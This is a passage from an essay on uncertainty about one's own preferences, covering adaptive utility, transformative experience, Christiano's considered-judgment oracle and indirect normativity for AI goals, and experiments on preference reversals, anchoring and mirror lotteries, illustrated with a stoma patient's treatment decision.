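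The result depends on the error being random. If people adapt to a stoma in ways this patient would not, their ratings will tend to be too high for this patient. If the patient expects them to be 15 points too high, the patient treats the 70 as 55, the estimate rises only to 47.5, and the patient still refuses. Hearing from ten more people would not help if all their ratings shared the same unknown bias.

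Averaging over θ also requires a common scale. Suppose the patient thinks they are equally likely to care most about privacy or about long life. If the utilities run from 0 to 1 on the first hypothesis and from 0 to 100 on the second, the average will depend almost entirely on the second. One solution, which Houlding attributes to Boutilier, assumes that the same outcomes are best and worst on every hypothesis and gives them the same utilities. Houlding drops this assumption and compares hypothetical gambles in which the prize is an outcome together with a particular set of preferences. This works mathematically, but a patient who can't say how much they value privacy may find questions about such gambles even harder.

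### When to stop asking

The patient can work out what the conversation is worth before having it. The new estimate will be halfway between 40 and whatever rating they hear, so only a rating above 60 would change the decision. On the patient's current beliefs, the chance of this is about 24%. When it happens, the stoma will look better than the alternative by about 8 points on average, and otherwise the conversation makes no difference. Before the conversation, the patient's future estimate has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so the exact expected gain is

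14.1 × [φ(0.707) − 0.707 × Φ(−0.707)] ≈ 2.0 points,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of its area to the left of a value. Houlding defines the value of information as the most utility a person would give up to get it. If the conversation costs more than 2 points in travel, distress or delay, the patient should not bother. Even learning θ exactly would be worth only about 4.

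If the patient had heard a rating of 10 instead of 70, their estimate would fall to 25, again with a standard deviation of 14. They would still have about a 4% chance of being better off with the stoma. But learning θ exactly would be worth only about 0.2 points, because it would rarely change the decision. A rational patient would therefore stop asking, with a rough idea of the value of life with a stoma and some chance of having the ranking wrong. So people can follow the remedy thesis as far as is sensible and still not know what they prefer.

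Cyert and DeGroot (1987) are more optimistic in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*. They treat trying new products as an investment in information, and expect that consumers will usually learn their utility functions quite precisely. This is plausible for things people buy often. Suppose the same numbers describe two restaurants, and one visit teaches a diner as much as one rating. Trying the unfamiliar restaurant lowers the expected enjoyment of that meal by 10 points but raises that of each later meal by about 2 points. The visit is worthwhile if the diner expects more than about five later meals, or slightly fewer if those meals will also teach them something. By contrast, a patient cannot try a permanent stoma and then choose again.

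Shoppers seem to look ahead a little when they choose brands. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which people chose brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always bought the brand they currently expected to like best.

When people can learn about their preferences, they have a reason to put off irreversible choices. In one of Houlding's examples, a machine works half the time. Its owner can replace it now at a cost of 1.5, next period at a cost of 1, or in the third period at a cost of 0.5. The owner does not know how much the breakdowns will bother them, but finds out after each period whether they bothered them more or less than expected. An owner who treated their current guess as final would replace the machine at once, but one who allows for learning keeps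 it for a period and then replaces it only if the breakdowns bothered them more than expected. This reduces the expected cost from 1.5 to 1.42. A cancer patient may not be able to wait, since the cancer could spread.

Houlding also shows that facts can be worthless to people who don't know what they want. Suppose the shopper faces two closed bags, one with an apple and one with a banana, and the fruit they prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. If the shopper knows which fruit they prefer, looking inside raises the expected utility of their choice from 0.5 to 1. But if they think they are equally likely to prefer either one, looking inside is worth nothing, because they still wouldn't know which bag to take. Precise survival figures could likewise be worthless to a patient who has no idea how to weigh survival against a stoma. However, knowing one's preferences better doesn't always make facts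 more valuable. If the shopper might either not care which fruit they get or strongly prefer bananas, looking inside becomes less valuable as they become surer that they don't care.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The patient could start with a rough guess of 40, give or take 20, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences people can't make even a rough estimate. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) discusses the decision to have a first child. It starts with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees red, she learns what it is like. Paul adds that until then, Mary can't know whether seeing red will be joyful or frightening, or how intense the feeling will be, so she can't know how much she will value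 it.

Paul thinks that people without children are in the same position. Nothing they have experienced is similar enough to having their own child for them to assign a value to what it will be like, so they can't calculate which choice has the higher expected value. They may have other reasons, such as wanting to pass on their genes, but the unknown value could be large enough to outweigh them. People who choose to remain childless have the same problem, because they are comparing their future with the same unknown.

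Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people learn something from it that they could not have learned otherwise, and personally transformative if it changes what they are like, for example by replacing their core preferences. Having a child is often both. When it is, prospective parents don't know what they will later prefer, and even if they did, they would still have to decide whether to act on those later preferences.

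Paul's own solution is for people to ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they will become, instead of trying to predict how good it will feel. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, object that this conflicts with her view that people choose authentically only if they imagine themselves in the outcomes. Someone can want to discover something without imagining what they will find. The solution is also of little use to the stoma patient, since hardly anyone wants a stoma to find out what it is like.

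Many philosophers deny that people are as ignorant as Paul claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their arguments. Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has at least some evidence about what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Her reply preserves her claim but narrows it, because whether an experience is transformative now depends on what the person has already done. Kind argues that some people are better at imagining than others, and that someone who is good at it could build on the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. It is harder to believe that someone could imagine having a new sense this way.

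The best reply seems to come from Dougherty and colleagues, whom Strohmaier and Messerli discuss. They separate what an experience is like from how good it is, and argue that people can learn how good it is from what others say and do. Without knowing how a stoma bag feels, the patient can still learn that most people who wear one find life acceptable.

Sarah Moss defends a version of Paul's conclusion. Suppose that half of all people who give birth find it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who can't tell which group they will be in does not know that their own chance is 50%. Patients therefore have good reason to be cautious about other people's ratings, but they can allow for this in the calculation. If the patient thinks the person who rated the stoma 70 may be quite unlike them and raises the standard deviation of the error from 20 to 40, the estimate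 rises only to 46 and the patient refuses. Paul could reply that a patient facing a truly new experience has no basis for choosing 40 over 20 or 80.

Mathony and Messerli compared people's predictions of their happiness for transformative and other events and found no systematic difference in accuracy. Paul's view might lead us to expect worse predictions for transformative events, so this result counts against her if predicting happiness is a fair test of the imagining she has in mind. But people could also be equally bad at predicting both.

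In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew answers Paul by reformulating decision theory to include the unknown utility in the description of the outcome, as Strohmaier and Messerli explain. Suppose 40% of parents who were once like you put the utility of having a child at 2, and 60% put it at 4. You then consider two outcomes, becoming a parent who values it at 2 and becoming one who values it at 4, so the expected utility of having a child is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. This is adaptive utility again, with probabilities taken from other people's testimony. Paul objects that someone who decides this way relies on statistics about strangers and so does not choose authentically. Isaacs objects that we cannot use ordinary utility theory to determine whether one parent's 4 means the same as another's.

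Reuter and Messerli show that people can sometimes decide without knowing the value of every factor. In their example, a person's decision about having a child depends 40% on what their partner wants, 35% on money and 25% on what parenthood will be like, which the person doesn't know. The partner wants a child and the money considerations are evenly balanced, so having a child scores 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575 before the unknown factor is counted. Even if that factor counts entirely against having a child, remaining childless scores only 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425.

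The method works only when the known factors favor one option by more than the unknown factor's weight. If the partner's wish had counted for 20% and money for 55%, the unknown factor could have tipped the decision. Reuter and Messerli found that people give the experience of parenthood a fairly low weight. Chituc and colleagues suspect that this is because people find the experience hard to judge, not because they care little about it.

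### Deciding for a later self

Suppose the patient is sure they would rate life with a stoma 70 after two years, but thinks this is because the stoma would change what they care about. Life with a stoma is worth 40 by their present values. The patient has to decide whether to go by their present or future rating, and Bayes' rule can't help because they aren't uncertain about either number.

Strohmaier and Messerli discuss three answers. The first, from Isaacs, is that the patient should act on their present preferences and refuse the stoma. Those preferences can include concern for their later self, just as people save now for a retirement they will want later. But people sometimes oppose what they expect to become. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Luke, who values hard work and saves less so that his older self can't retire and go fishing. They doubt that present preferences alone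 should settle such a conflict.

Ullmann-Margalit suggests asking which preferences one would prefer to have. The patient might be glad to become someone who no longer minds a stoma, or might dread becoming that person. But this preference about preferences could also change after the operation, and the patient would then have to choose between the earlier and later versions.

The third answer comes from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), which treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group on whose behalf the present self decides. For each option, the present self takes a weighted average of the utilities that all these selves would assign to the outcome, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose we ignore the patient's past selves, and the treatment without a stoma is worth 50 to every other self. The stoma is worth 40 to the present self and 70 to the future self,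 so if the future self has weight w, the average is 40(1 − w) + 70w = 40 + 30w. On this model, the patient should choose the stoma if w is greater than one third.

Once the patient stops treating the rating of 70 as evidence about a fixed preference, the decision depends on how much the later self matters rather than on how reliable the rating is. The patient cannot learn how much the later self matters from a survey of former patients.

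Pettigrew lets the weights depend on how closely connected the selves are. The connections include shared memories and beliefs, similar values, and benefits from an earlier self's sacrifices. A later self with very different values therefore tends to get less weight. This gives some protection against an adviser who replaces a person's values and then points to that person's satisfaction. But it also reduces the weight of a later self whose values changed for good reasons.

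A self with a small weight can still change the decision if it feels strongly. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Anne, who wants to travel but may come to prefer settling down with a child. Her past, present and future selves have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. They rate settling down at 2, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.4, and travelling at 1, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.6, so she should travel. But suppose half the future weight belongs to a possible self who would rate settling down at 5. The average for settling down rises to 1.85, so Anne should settle down. That possible self has a weight of only 0.15, so the decision depends heavily on whether its 5 is on the same scale as the present self's 2.

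Pettigrew's theory also shows why "I'll be glad I did it" is a poor reason for a choice. Suppose he is choosing between a bleak book and a cheerful one and has no preference. Whichever he reads, he will be glad that he did not read the other. But the bleak book would leave him with a low opinion of both, while the cheerful one would leave him with a high opinion of the book he read. He should compare how much he would value each book after reading it. Similarly, most people with a stoma and most people without one could be glad of the treatment they had, so a new patient could not learn from their gladness which group was better off.

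These rules for choosing take the changes in people's preferences as given. Strohmaier and Messerli also propose a model of when preferences change. Each preference has a degree of commitment, and an experience can change the preference only if it is intense enough relative to that commitment. A medical student may reconsider medicine after a patient dies, but should not after a paper cut. Commitment is separate from how strong the preference is, so someone may prefer one band to another only slightly and still be very hard to talk out of it. To test the model, researchers would need to measure the intensity of an experience without looking at whether it changed anyone's mind, because otherwise the model would fit any result.

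### Consulting one's own best answers

People can also use reasoning to find out what they value. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes an extreme version in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. A person has a few days to answer a question. They can think, write programs, run experiments and talk to a friend. They can also consult an oracle, J, which immediately answers any question. Christiano writes R^J for the answers the person gives with J's help. If J's answers are already good, the person can presumably improve on them or at least match them.

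J is the person's considered judgment when J = R^J, meaning that the oracle already gives the answers the person would reach after days of thought with its help. More reflection of this kind then changes nothing. The patient could ask J whether they would get used to a stoma, which of their fears rest on mistakes, and how they should approach the whole decision. J would answer each question as the patient would after spending the same few days on it with J's help.

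Christiano points out that at least one such J always exists if its answers can be random, even though the definition looks circular. For a single yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that J answers yes, and let f(p) be the probability that the person answers yes after consulting J. If f is continuous, its graph crosses the unit square from left to right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where f(p) = p.

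Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many questions at once. Christiano limits questions and answers to files of at most a gigabyte, so a random J is a long but finite list of probabilities. The person can consult J only finitely many times in a few days, so a small change in J's probabilities makes only a small change in the probabilities of the person's answers. The map from J to R^J is therefore continuous, and the theorem guarantees a fixed point.

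The theorem does not guarantee that a fixed point is useful or unique. If a contrary person always gives the opposite of J's answer, then f(p) = 1 − p, and the only fixed point is p = 0.5, so this person's considered judgment is a coin toss. If a trusting person always repeats J's answer, every value of p is a fixed point. For example, if a patient asks J how much of their life expectancy they would give up to avoid a stoma, and always repeats the reply, their considered judgment could be 10% or 40%.

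The definition works much better when people can break questions down. In Christiano's example, someone wants to know whether White can win from a chess position. For each move White could make, the person asks J whether White wins from the resulting position, with Black to play. If the answer is yes for any move, White can win. When Black is to play, the person checks that White wins after every possible reply. Suppose White has two moves, one that lets Black deliver checkmate and one that lets White deliver checkmate whatever Black does. J answers no for the first and yes for the second, so the person answers yes.

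Anyone can recognize checkmate without J's help. Correct answers about finished games lead to correct answers about positions one move earlier, then two, and so on back to the start. The person has to watch for games that repeat positions. Otherwise two positions may each depend on the other, and J can assign them any result consistently.

Questions about preferences are harder to break down this way. A patient can answer some simple ones directly, such as whether they want to live longer, all else being equal. But it's hard to see which simple questions would settle how many months of life bodily privacy is worth. If the questions about this trade-off break down only into one another, the patient's answers may be consistent without being correct, like those for repeating chess positions.

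Reflection also cannot replace evidence. Christiano notes that a person's considered judgment about the weight of Mars will be inaccurate unless they have the relevant data or can collect it in a few days. Likewise, if thinking alone could not reveal what living with a stoma is like, the patient can't learn it from J. The most J could provide is advice to ask someone who has one.

### Christiano's doubts

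Christiano worries that people may not be capable enough to benefit from the process. A four-year-old who used it to answer a question about political economy would probably do no better than their first reaction. The child would also play terrible chess, even with access to J, because a four-year-old wouldn't think to ask how to approach the question. Christiano thinks adults may be above a threshold beyond which good methods lead to better ones. If there is no such threshold, the child's failure suggests that adults will also get wrong answers, though Christiano would still expect those answers to be much wiser than what adults believe now.

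Christiano also worries that errors could spread from one answer to another. When people search through every possible argument, they may find one that is highly persuasive but wrong. In the worst case, some answer V would lead anyone who read it to give V as the answer to their own question. J could then answer every question with V and still satisfy J = R^J. He thinks this case is unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without J's help, but he takes milder versions seriously.

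Christiano's remedy is to check every step in great detail. Checking helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and each round of checking corrects half of the wrong answers but spoils 5% of the right ones. After one round 14 are wrong, and after many rounds about 9. If only 5 were wrong at the start, the first round would raise the number to about 7. His intuition is that careful people can do better than this.

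A more basic objection is that we know little about why long reflection leads to good results when it does. A person thinking alone may well get stuck or go badly wrong, and groups often do too. Societies seem to make progress over the very long run, but nobody knows how to reproduce what makes this possible. Christiano's process allows conversations with a friend, but J only returns answers that the same person would give. If the patient has never questioned a family belief that illness is shameful, every answer from J may take that belief for granted.

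### Instructions for a machine

Christiano designed the process to specify what a powerful machine should do when its builders cannot write down their own values. The machine would ask J, "What should the machine do?" and act on the answer. Nobody has such an oracle, so the machine would predict J's answers. In 99% of cases it would use its prediction, and in the other 1% a person would work through the question with the machine's help, giving the machine an answer to learn from. Christiano found that training the machine on random questions would not work, because nearly all of them would be meaningless, and it could do very well on those while getting every real question wrong. He therefore has the machine practice on the kinds of questions that it and the person ask.

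This is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, specifying a goal by describing how to work it out instead of stating it. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gave an earlier version. Christiano believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it adequate for controlling AI.

Christiano's *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, applies the idea to individual actions, defining an action's value as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. A machine that was unsure of this judgment would choose the action with the highest expected value. Christiano thinks judging actions may be easier than judging whole possible worlds, because people might have to think for so long to evaluate a world properly that they would become very different. Judging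 actions instead partly avoids Rosati's question about why a person should listen to a transformed version of themselves, but only if it requires modest reflection.

Other proposals in AI research divide the work of reflection differently. A group of people could think for years, or simulations of their brains could do so faster. A machine could predict what a person would say after a week and show them the prediction today, so they could continue from there. Two AI systems could argue about what someone values while the person judges the debate. Or a machine could work out by itself what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

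These methods differ in how much the person takes part and whether they can understand the result. After a week's thought, the patient can usually say what changed their mind. If a machine predicts the conclusion of a thousand years of thought, the patient may have no way to tell whether it is their own preference, a new one or a mistake. Some methods never produce a stated conclusion, and the person's supposed values appear only in what the machine does.

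### Predicting slow answers from fast ones

These proposals depend on predicting what people would say after more thought. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested whether algorithms could learn to do this from many fast judgments and a few slow ones, which are expensive to collect.

Volunteers did two tasks. In one, they estimated the probability that a numerical comparison was true, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They gave a first answer within 15 seconds, then could revise it over the next minute and again over the three minutes after that. In the other task, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, and they had more time and could search the web. The numerical task produced the larger dataset, with 18,577 judgments from 619 people.

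Many people began near 50% and became more confident with time. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow judgments during training, the best algorithm for the numerical task predicted slow answers with a mean squared error of 0.112. With none hidden, the best result was 0.098, and predicting 50% every time gave 0.138. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of whether quick answers are good substitutes for slow ones, because the two kinds of answers were too similar.

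They also had trouble separating real differences between people from noise. One of the best methods used everyone's answers to a question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. Current language models could use the wording far better, but they would not remove the noise in people's answers.

Both tasks had correct answers, so even good predictions would have shown little about preferences. In a third task, the researchers asked scientists how useful particular machine learning papers would be for their own work, which is closer to the stoma patient's problem. The researchers couldn't use the results because too few volunteers took part.

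## Experiments that ask for the same preference in two ways

Because researchers can't look up a person's preference as they can a physical fact, they can test a stated preference by asking for it in two ways and seeing whether the answers agree.

Suppose a patient choosing between two treatments picks the one without a stoma, but gives the other a higher score when rating each out of 100. These answers violate procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should give the same result. Either the patient has a fixed preference and at least one answer misreports it, or the patient has no fixed preference. Before drawing either conclusion, a researcher has to rule out carelessness, misunderstanding and a change of mind.

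### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They had noticed that the chance of winning mostly determines which bets people choose, while the amount of money mostly determines the prices people put on them. So they made pairs of bets in which one was more likely to win and the other paid more if it won. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

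In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the two bets in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had chosen the likely bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they priced the long shot higher, and 127 students did so every time. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced it higher 94% of the time. So a student's choice was almost no help in predicting which bet he would price higher.

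The students did not seem indifferent between the bets. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated the strength of their preference for the likely bet at about 3.1 on average, whether or not they later contradicted it.

No money was at stake in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 students played the bets for real. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that offer, and otherwise he played it. This rule discourages exaggeration, because someone who thinks a bet is worth $4 but asks for $6 will miss an offer of $5. The students also chose and priced everything three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Even so, they priced the long shot higher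 in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the likely bet. They made the opposite reversal in 11% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot.

These answers can cost people money. Suppose a student prefers the likely bet but values it at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for $6, swap it for the likely bet, and buy that back for $3.50. The student would have no bet and $2.50 less than he started with. Slovic reports that some people kept to this pattern, so the experimenters could have repeated the trades and taken more of their money.

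### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit this work as applied to economics, and reported them in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They thought so much was at stake because the reversals, taken at face value, suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices."

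Slovic says they drew up a list of 13 criticisms and possible artifacts, any of which would have made the effect irrelevant to economics. They offered special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and checked whether people were naming high prices as a bargaining tactic. One item was that psychologists had run the earlier experiments, which might have made participants behave oddly, so economists ran the new sessions. To their surprise, many reversals remained.

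Other economists also found reversals when they raised the stakes or put the cash on a desk in front of the participants. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also repeated their experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). For one pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the likely bet asked a higher price for the long shot. Researchers eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

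### Why the long shot gets a high price

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjust too little, so they end up with a higher price when they start from $16 than when they start from $4. A choice between two bets has no such natural starting point.

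Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. Raising the long shot's prize relative to the likely bet's made people more likely to price the long shot higher, but had no effect on which bet they chose. Raising the long shot's possible loss made people avoid choosing it, but did not affect the prices. In this experiment, people also stated the most they would pay for a bet, whereas in the first they stated the least they would sell it for. Their prices for long shots averaged 4 cents below the expected value, compared with $3.56 above it in the first experiment, and reversals were less common. The participants and bets were different too, so we can't attribute the whole change to the wording. But even the price people put on a bet seems to depend on how they are asked for it.

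A related explanation, which Slovic calls compatibility, is that people give more weight to features in the same units as their answer. Prices are in dollars, so dollar prizes get extra weight when people set a price. When he and his colleagues replaced the money with prizes such as a week of free movies or dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur when no risk is involved. In another study, participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher price on the later payment.

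Some reversals depend more on people wanting a good reason for their choice. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people about two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Given all the figures, 67% chose the program that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. Choosing that program is easy to defend, but filling in the missing figure forces people to decide how much each extra life is worth. A stoma patient might likewise choose the treatment that offers a longer life, but name a large number when asked how many months they would give up to avoid the stoma.

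Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to identify where the disagreement between prices and choices comes from. Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but prices the likely bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. The researcher then offers a choice between each bet and $5 in cash. If the person takes the cash over the long shot, their price for the long shot was too high compared with their choices. If they take the likely bet over the cash, their price for the likely bet was too low. If they prefer the long shot to the cash and the cash to the likely bet, their choices form a circle. Only 10% of reversals were circles. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone.

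When people choose the likely bet but put a higher price on the long shot, the mistake could be in either the choice or the price. Slovic points out that "overpricing" the long shot only means pricing it high compared with one's choices. Someone who trusts prices more could use the same data to say that people choose the long shot too rarely. The highway example shows why we shouldn't automatically side with choices, since people who choose by the number of lives saved may be ignoring the cost altogether.

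### One at a time or side by side

Another kind of experiment varies what people can compare. In the 1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries and for sets of dinnerware. Some people saw two versions of an item, and others saw only one.

| Item | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
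| Dictionary with 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $33 | $30 |
| Dinnerware, 40 pieces, 9 of them broken | $23 | $32 |

Hsee explained the dictionary result by how easy each feature is to evaluate. Anyone can see that a torn cover is worse than an intact one, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore responds to 10,000 entries much as they would to 20,000, and the number has little effect on the price. Seeing both dictionaries gives people a reference point, so they can easily tell that one has twice as many entries.

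If this is right, giving people a reference point should have the same effect as showing them both items. Hsee tested this with two CD changers that held different numbers of discs and had different levels of sound distortion, 0.003% and 0.01%. People's ranking depended on whether they saw the machines together or separately, but this difference disappeared when Hsee told them that distortion in most models ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. This is good evidence for his explanation because he changed only how easily people could judge the distortion. It also shows why giving a patient accurate facts may not be enough. A patient told that a treatment has a 12% risk of recurrence, with nothing to compare it to, may give the figure almost no weight next to the thought of a stoma.

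The dinnerware experiment is a rare case where we can say which answer was wrong. The larger set contained all 24 pieces in the smaller set plus seven more intact ones, so nobody who can throw away the broken pieces should pay less for it, whatever their taste. The same argument doesn't apply to the dictionaries, because people can reasonably disagree about how much a torn cover matters.

Comparing options side by side can also mislead people. Someone comparing two televisions in a shop may pay a lot for a slightly sharper picture, then never notice the difference at home, where there is only one television. A patient comparing treatments may likewise focus on a small difference that will hardly affect life with either one. But the patient probably can't weigh recurrence risks sensibly without some comparison.

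### Prices from a Social Security number

A person could pass all these tests and still have made up their values on the spot. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued for this possibility in 2003 and called it coherent arbitrariness. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each. The digits were effectively random, but the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16.09 for the fifth with the lowest.

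Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The arbitrary number affected how much they would pay overall, but their prices still made sense relative to each other. The students would have seemed to have well-defined preferences to an economist who studied only how they responded to differences between products.

Later experiments found much weaker anchoring effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found little anchoring when they asked people to value ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In a large experiment, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman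 and Randolph Sloof (2020) asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price. The price had no detectable effect on what people then said the wine was worth.

Anchors can still matter when people might take them as a hint about the right price, so part of the original effect may come from people reasonably guessing what something costs rather than from lacking values of their own. The threefold difference in keyboard prices now looks like a poor guide to how easily a random number can shift people's valuations. Even so, if something arbitrary sets a person's first answer and they keep their later answers consistent with it, their consistency does not show that they had the preference all along.

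### Doubt about one's own valuation

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of an answer, as Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber did in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023). Participants stated how much money for certain would be as good to them as a lottery ticket. Then they said how likely it was that the ticket's true value to them lay within a narrow range around that amount. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt about one's own valuation cognitive uncertainty, which is separate from uncertainty about whether the ticket will win.

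They used this measure to study a well-known pattern in how people value risks. A 10% chance of winning $25 pays $2.50 on average, but people typically value it at more than that, and value a 90% chance at less than its average payoff of $22.50. With losses the pattern reverses, and people pay too much to avoid unlikely losses and too little to avoid likely ones. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern. It is central to prospect theory, their account of risky choice, which attributes it to people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

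Another explanation, from Enke and Graeber, is that people who are unsure what a ticket is worth to them cautiously move their answer toward some middling value. Suppose a person's own estimate equals the average payoff, but they give it a weight of 0.8 and give $12.50, the middle of the range, a weight of 0.2. They will value the 10% chance at 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, and the 90% chance at 0.8 × 22.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $20.50. These values follow the usual pattern for gains even though the person has no special attitude to small or large probabilities. As the explanation predicts, people who reported more doubt responded less to changes in the probabilities.

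This comes close to measuring what the access thesis describes, since people are reporting that they don't know exactly what something is worth to them. It is less clear that they think they have made a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) asked people how confident they were in their choices between lotteries, and found that low confidence often had other sources. Some people worried that the gamble would turn out badly. Others were nearly indifferent between the options, or felt that there was more than one reasonable way to choose. These results are compatible with the link between doubt and weaker responses to probabilities, but they suggest that we shouldn't discard a patient's answer just because the patient is unsure of it.

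### Lotteries with the risk removed

The lottery experiments have the same problem as the bets. If someone values a 10% chance of $25 at $5, they might be making a mistake, or they might enjoy long shots. To try to distinguish the two, Oprea (2024) created tasks that look like lotteries but have a correct answer, in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*.

Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which in this example is $2.50 for certain. Anyone who understands the mirror should value it at exactly $2.50, whatever their attitude to risk.

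But in the main experiment, with 184 participants, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Oprea also tested loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains. One task offered equal chances of losing $10 and winning some larger amount. When the possible win was $14, its mirror paid the average, $2, for certain, yet some people required a larger "win" to accept. This apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong as in real lotteries. People who made larger errors of the usual kind in mirrors also departed further from the average payoff in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62.

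Oprea concludes that much of what economists have taken for attitudes to risk is mistakes people make because the options are complicated. People avoid the effort of working out the value properly and use a rough shortcut. Making the arithmetic easier barely changed the results, so the trouble did not seem to be that people couldn't multiply. Asking people to state a price instead of choosing from a list of amounts changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, which fits well with the older work on reversals. Among students playing for five times the usual stakes, the fourfold pattern became weaker in both versions, and the mirror pattern fell to 82% of the strength of the lottery pattern.

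Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu disputed Oprea's conclusion in a 2025 comment, also called *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity*, arguing that the experiment confused people. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% valued some clearly worse option above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. He puts the rate in earlier studies at about 3%. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the median value of each mirror was correct or nearly so, while the median values of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

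In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they went along. He also shows that even people who made no errors on the questions still misvalue mirrors in the usual direction on average. About three-quarters of their wrong valuations lean that way, and their errors in valuing mirrors still predict their behavior in lotteries.

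The earlier formula shows why the choice between averages and medians matters. If everyone puts a weight of 0.2 on the middle of the range, both the average and the median value of the $2.50 mirror will be $4.50. If instead 80% of people answer correctly and 20% click at random between $0 and $25, the average is still $4.50, but the median is $2.50. So we can't tell from the average alone whether people shared a shortcut or a minority weren't paying attention.

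The direction of the errors doesn't settle the question either. A person clicking at random will overvalue the 10% mirror about nine times out of ten, because most of the possible answers are above $2.50. People who click at random in mirrors probably do so in lotteries too, which would contribute to the correlation. But the median answer could be correct even if a large minority used the shortcut. Simonsohn and his colleagues attribute the remaining errors to confusion and random answers, but have not shown that these explain all of them.

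Simple choices would help, because random clicking then pushes the results toward an even split and cannot create the fourfold pattern. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices for mirrors and lotteries, but Wu found large differences between them in an experiment that Data Colada describes.

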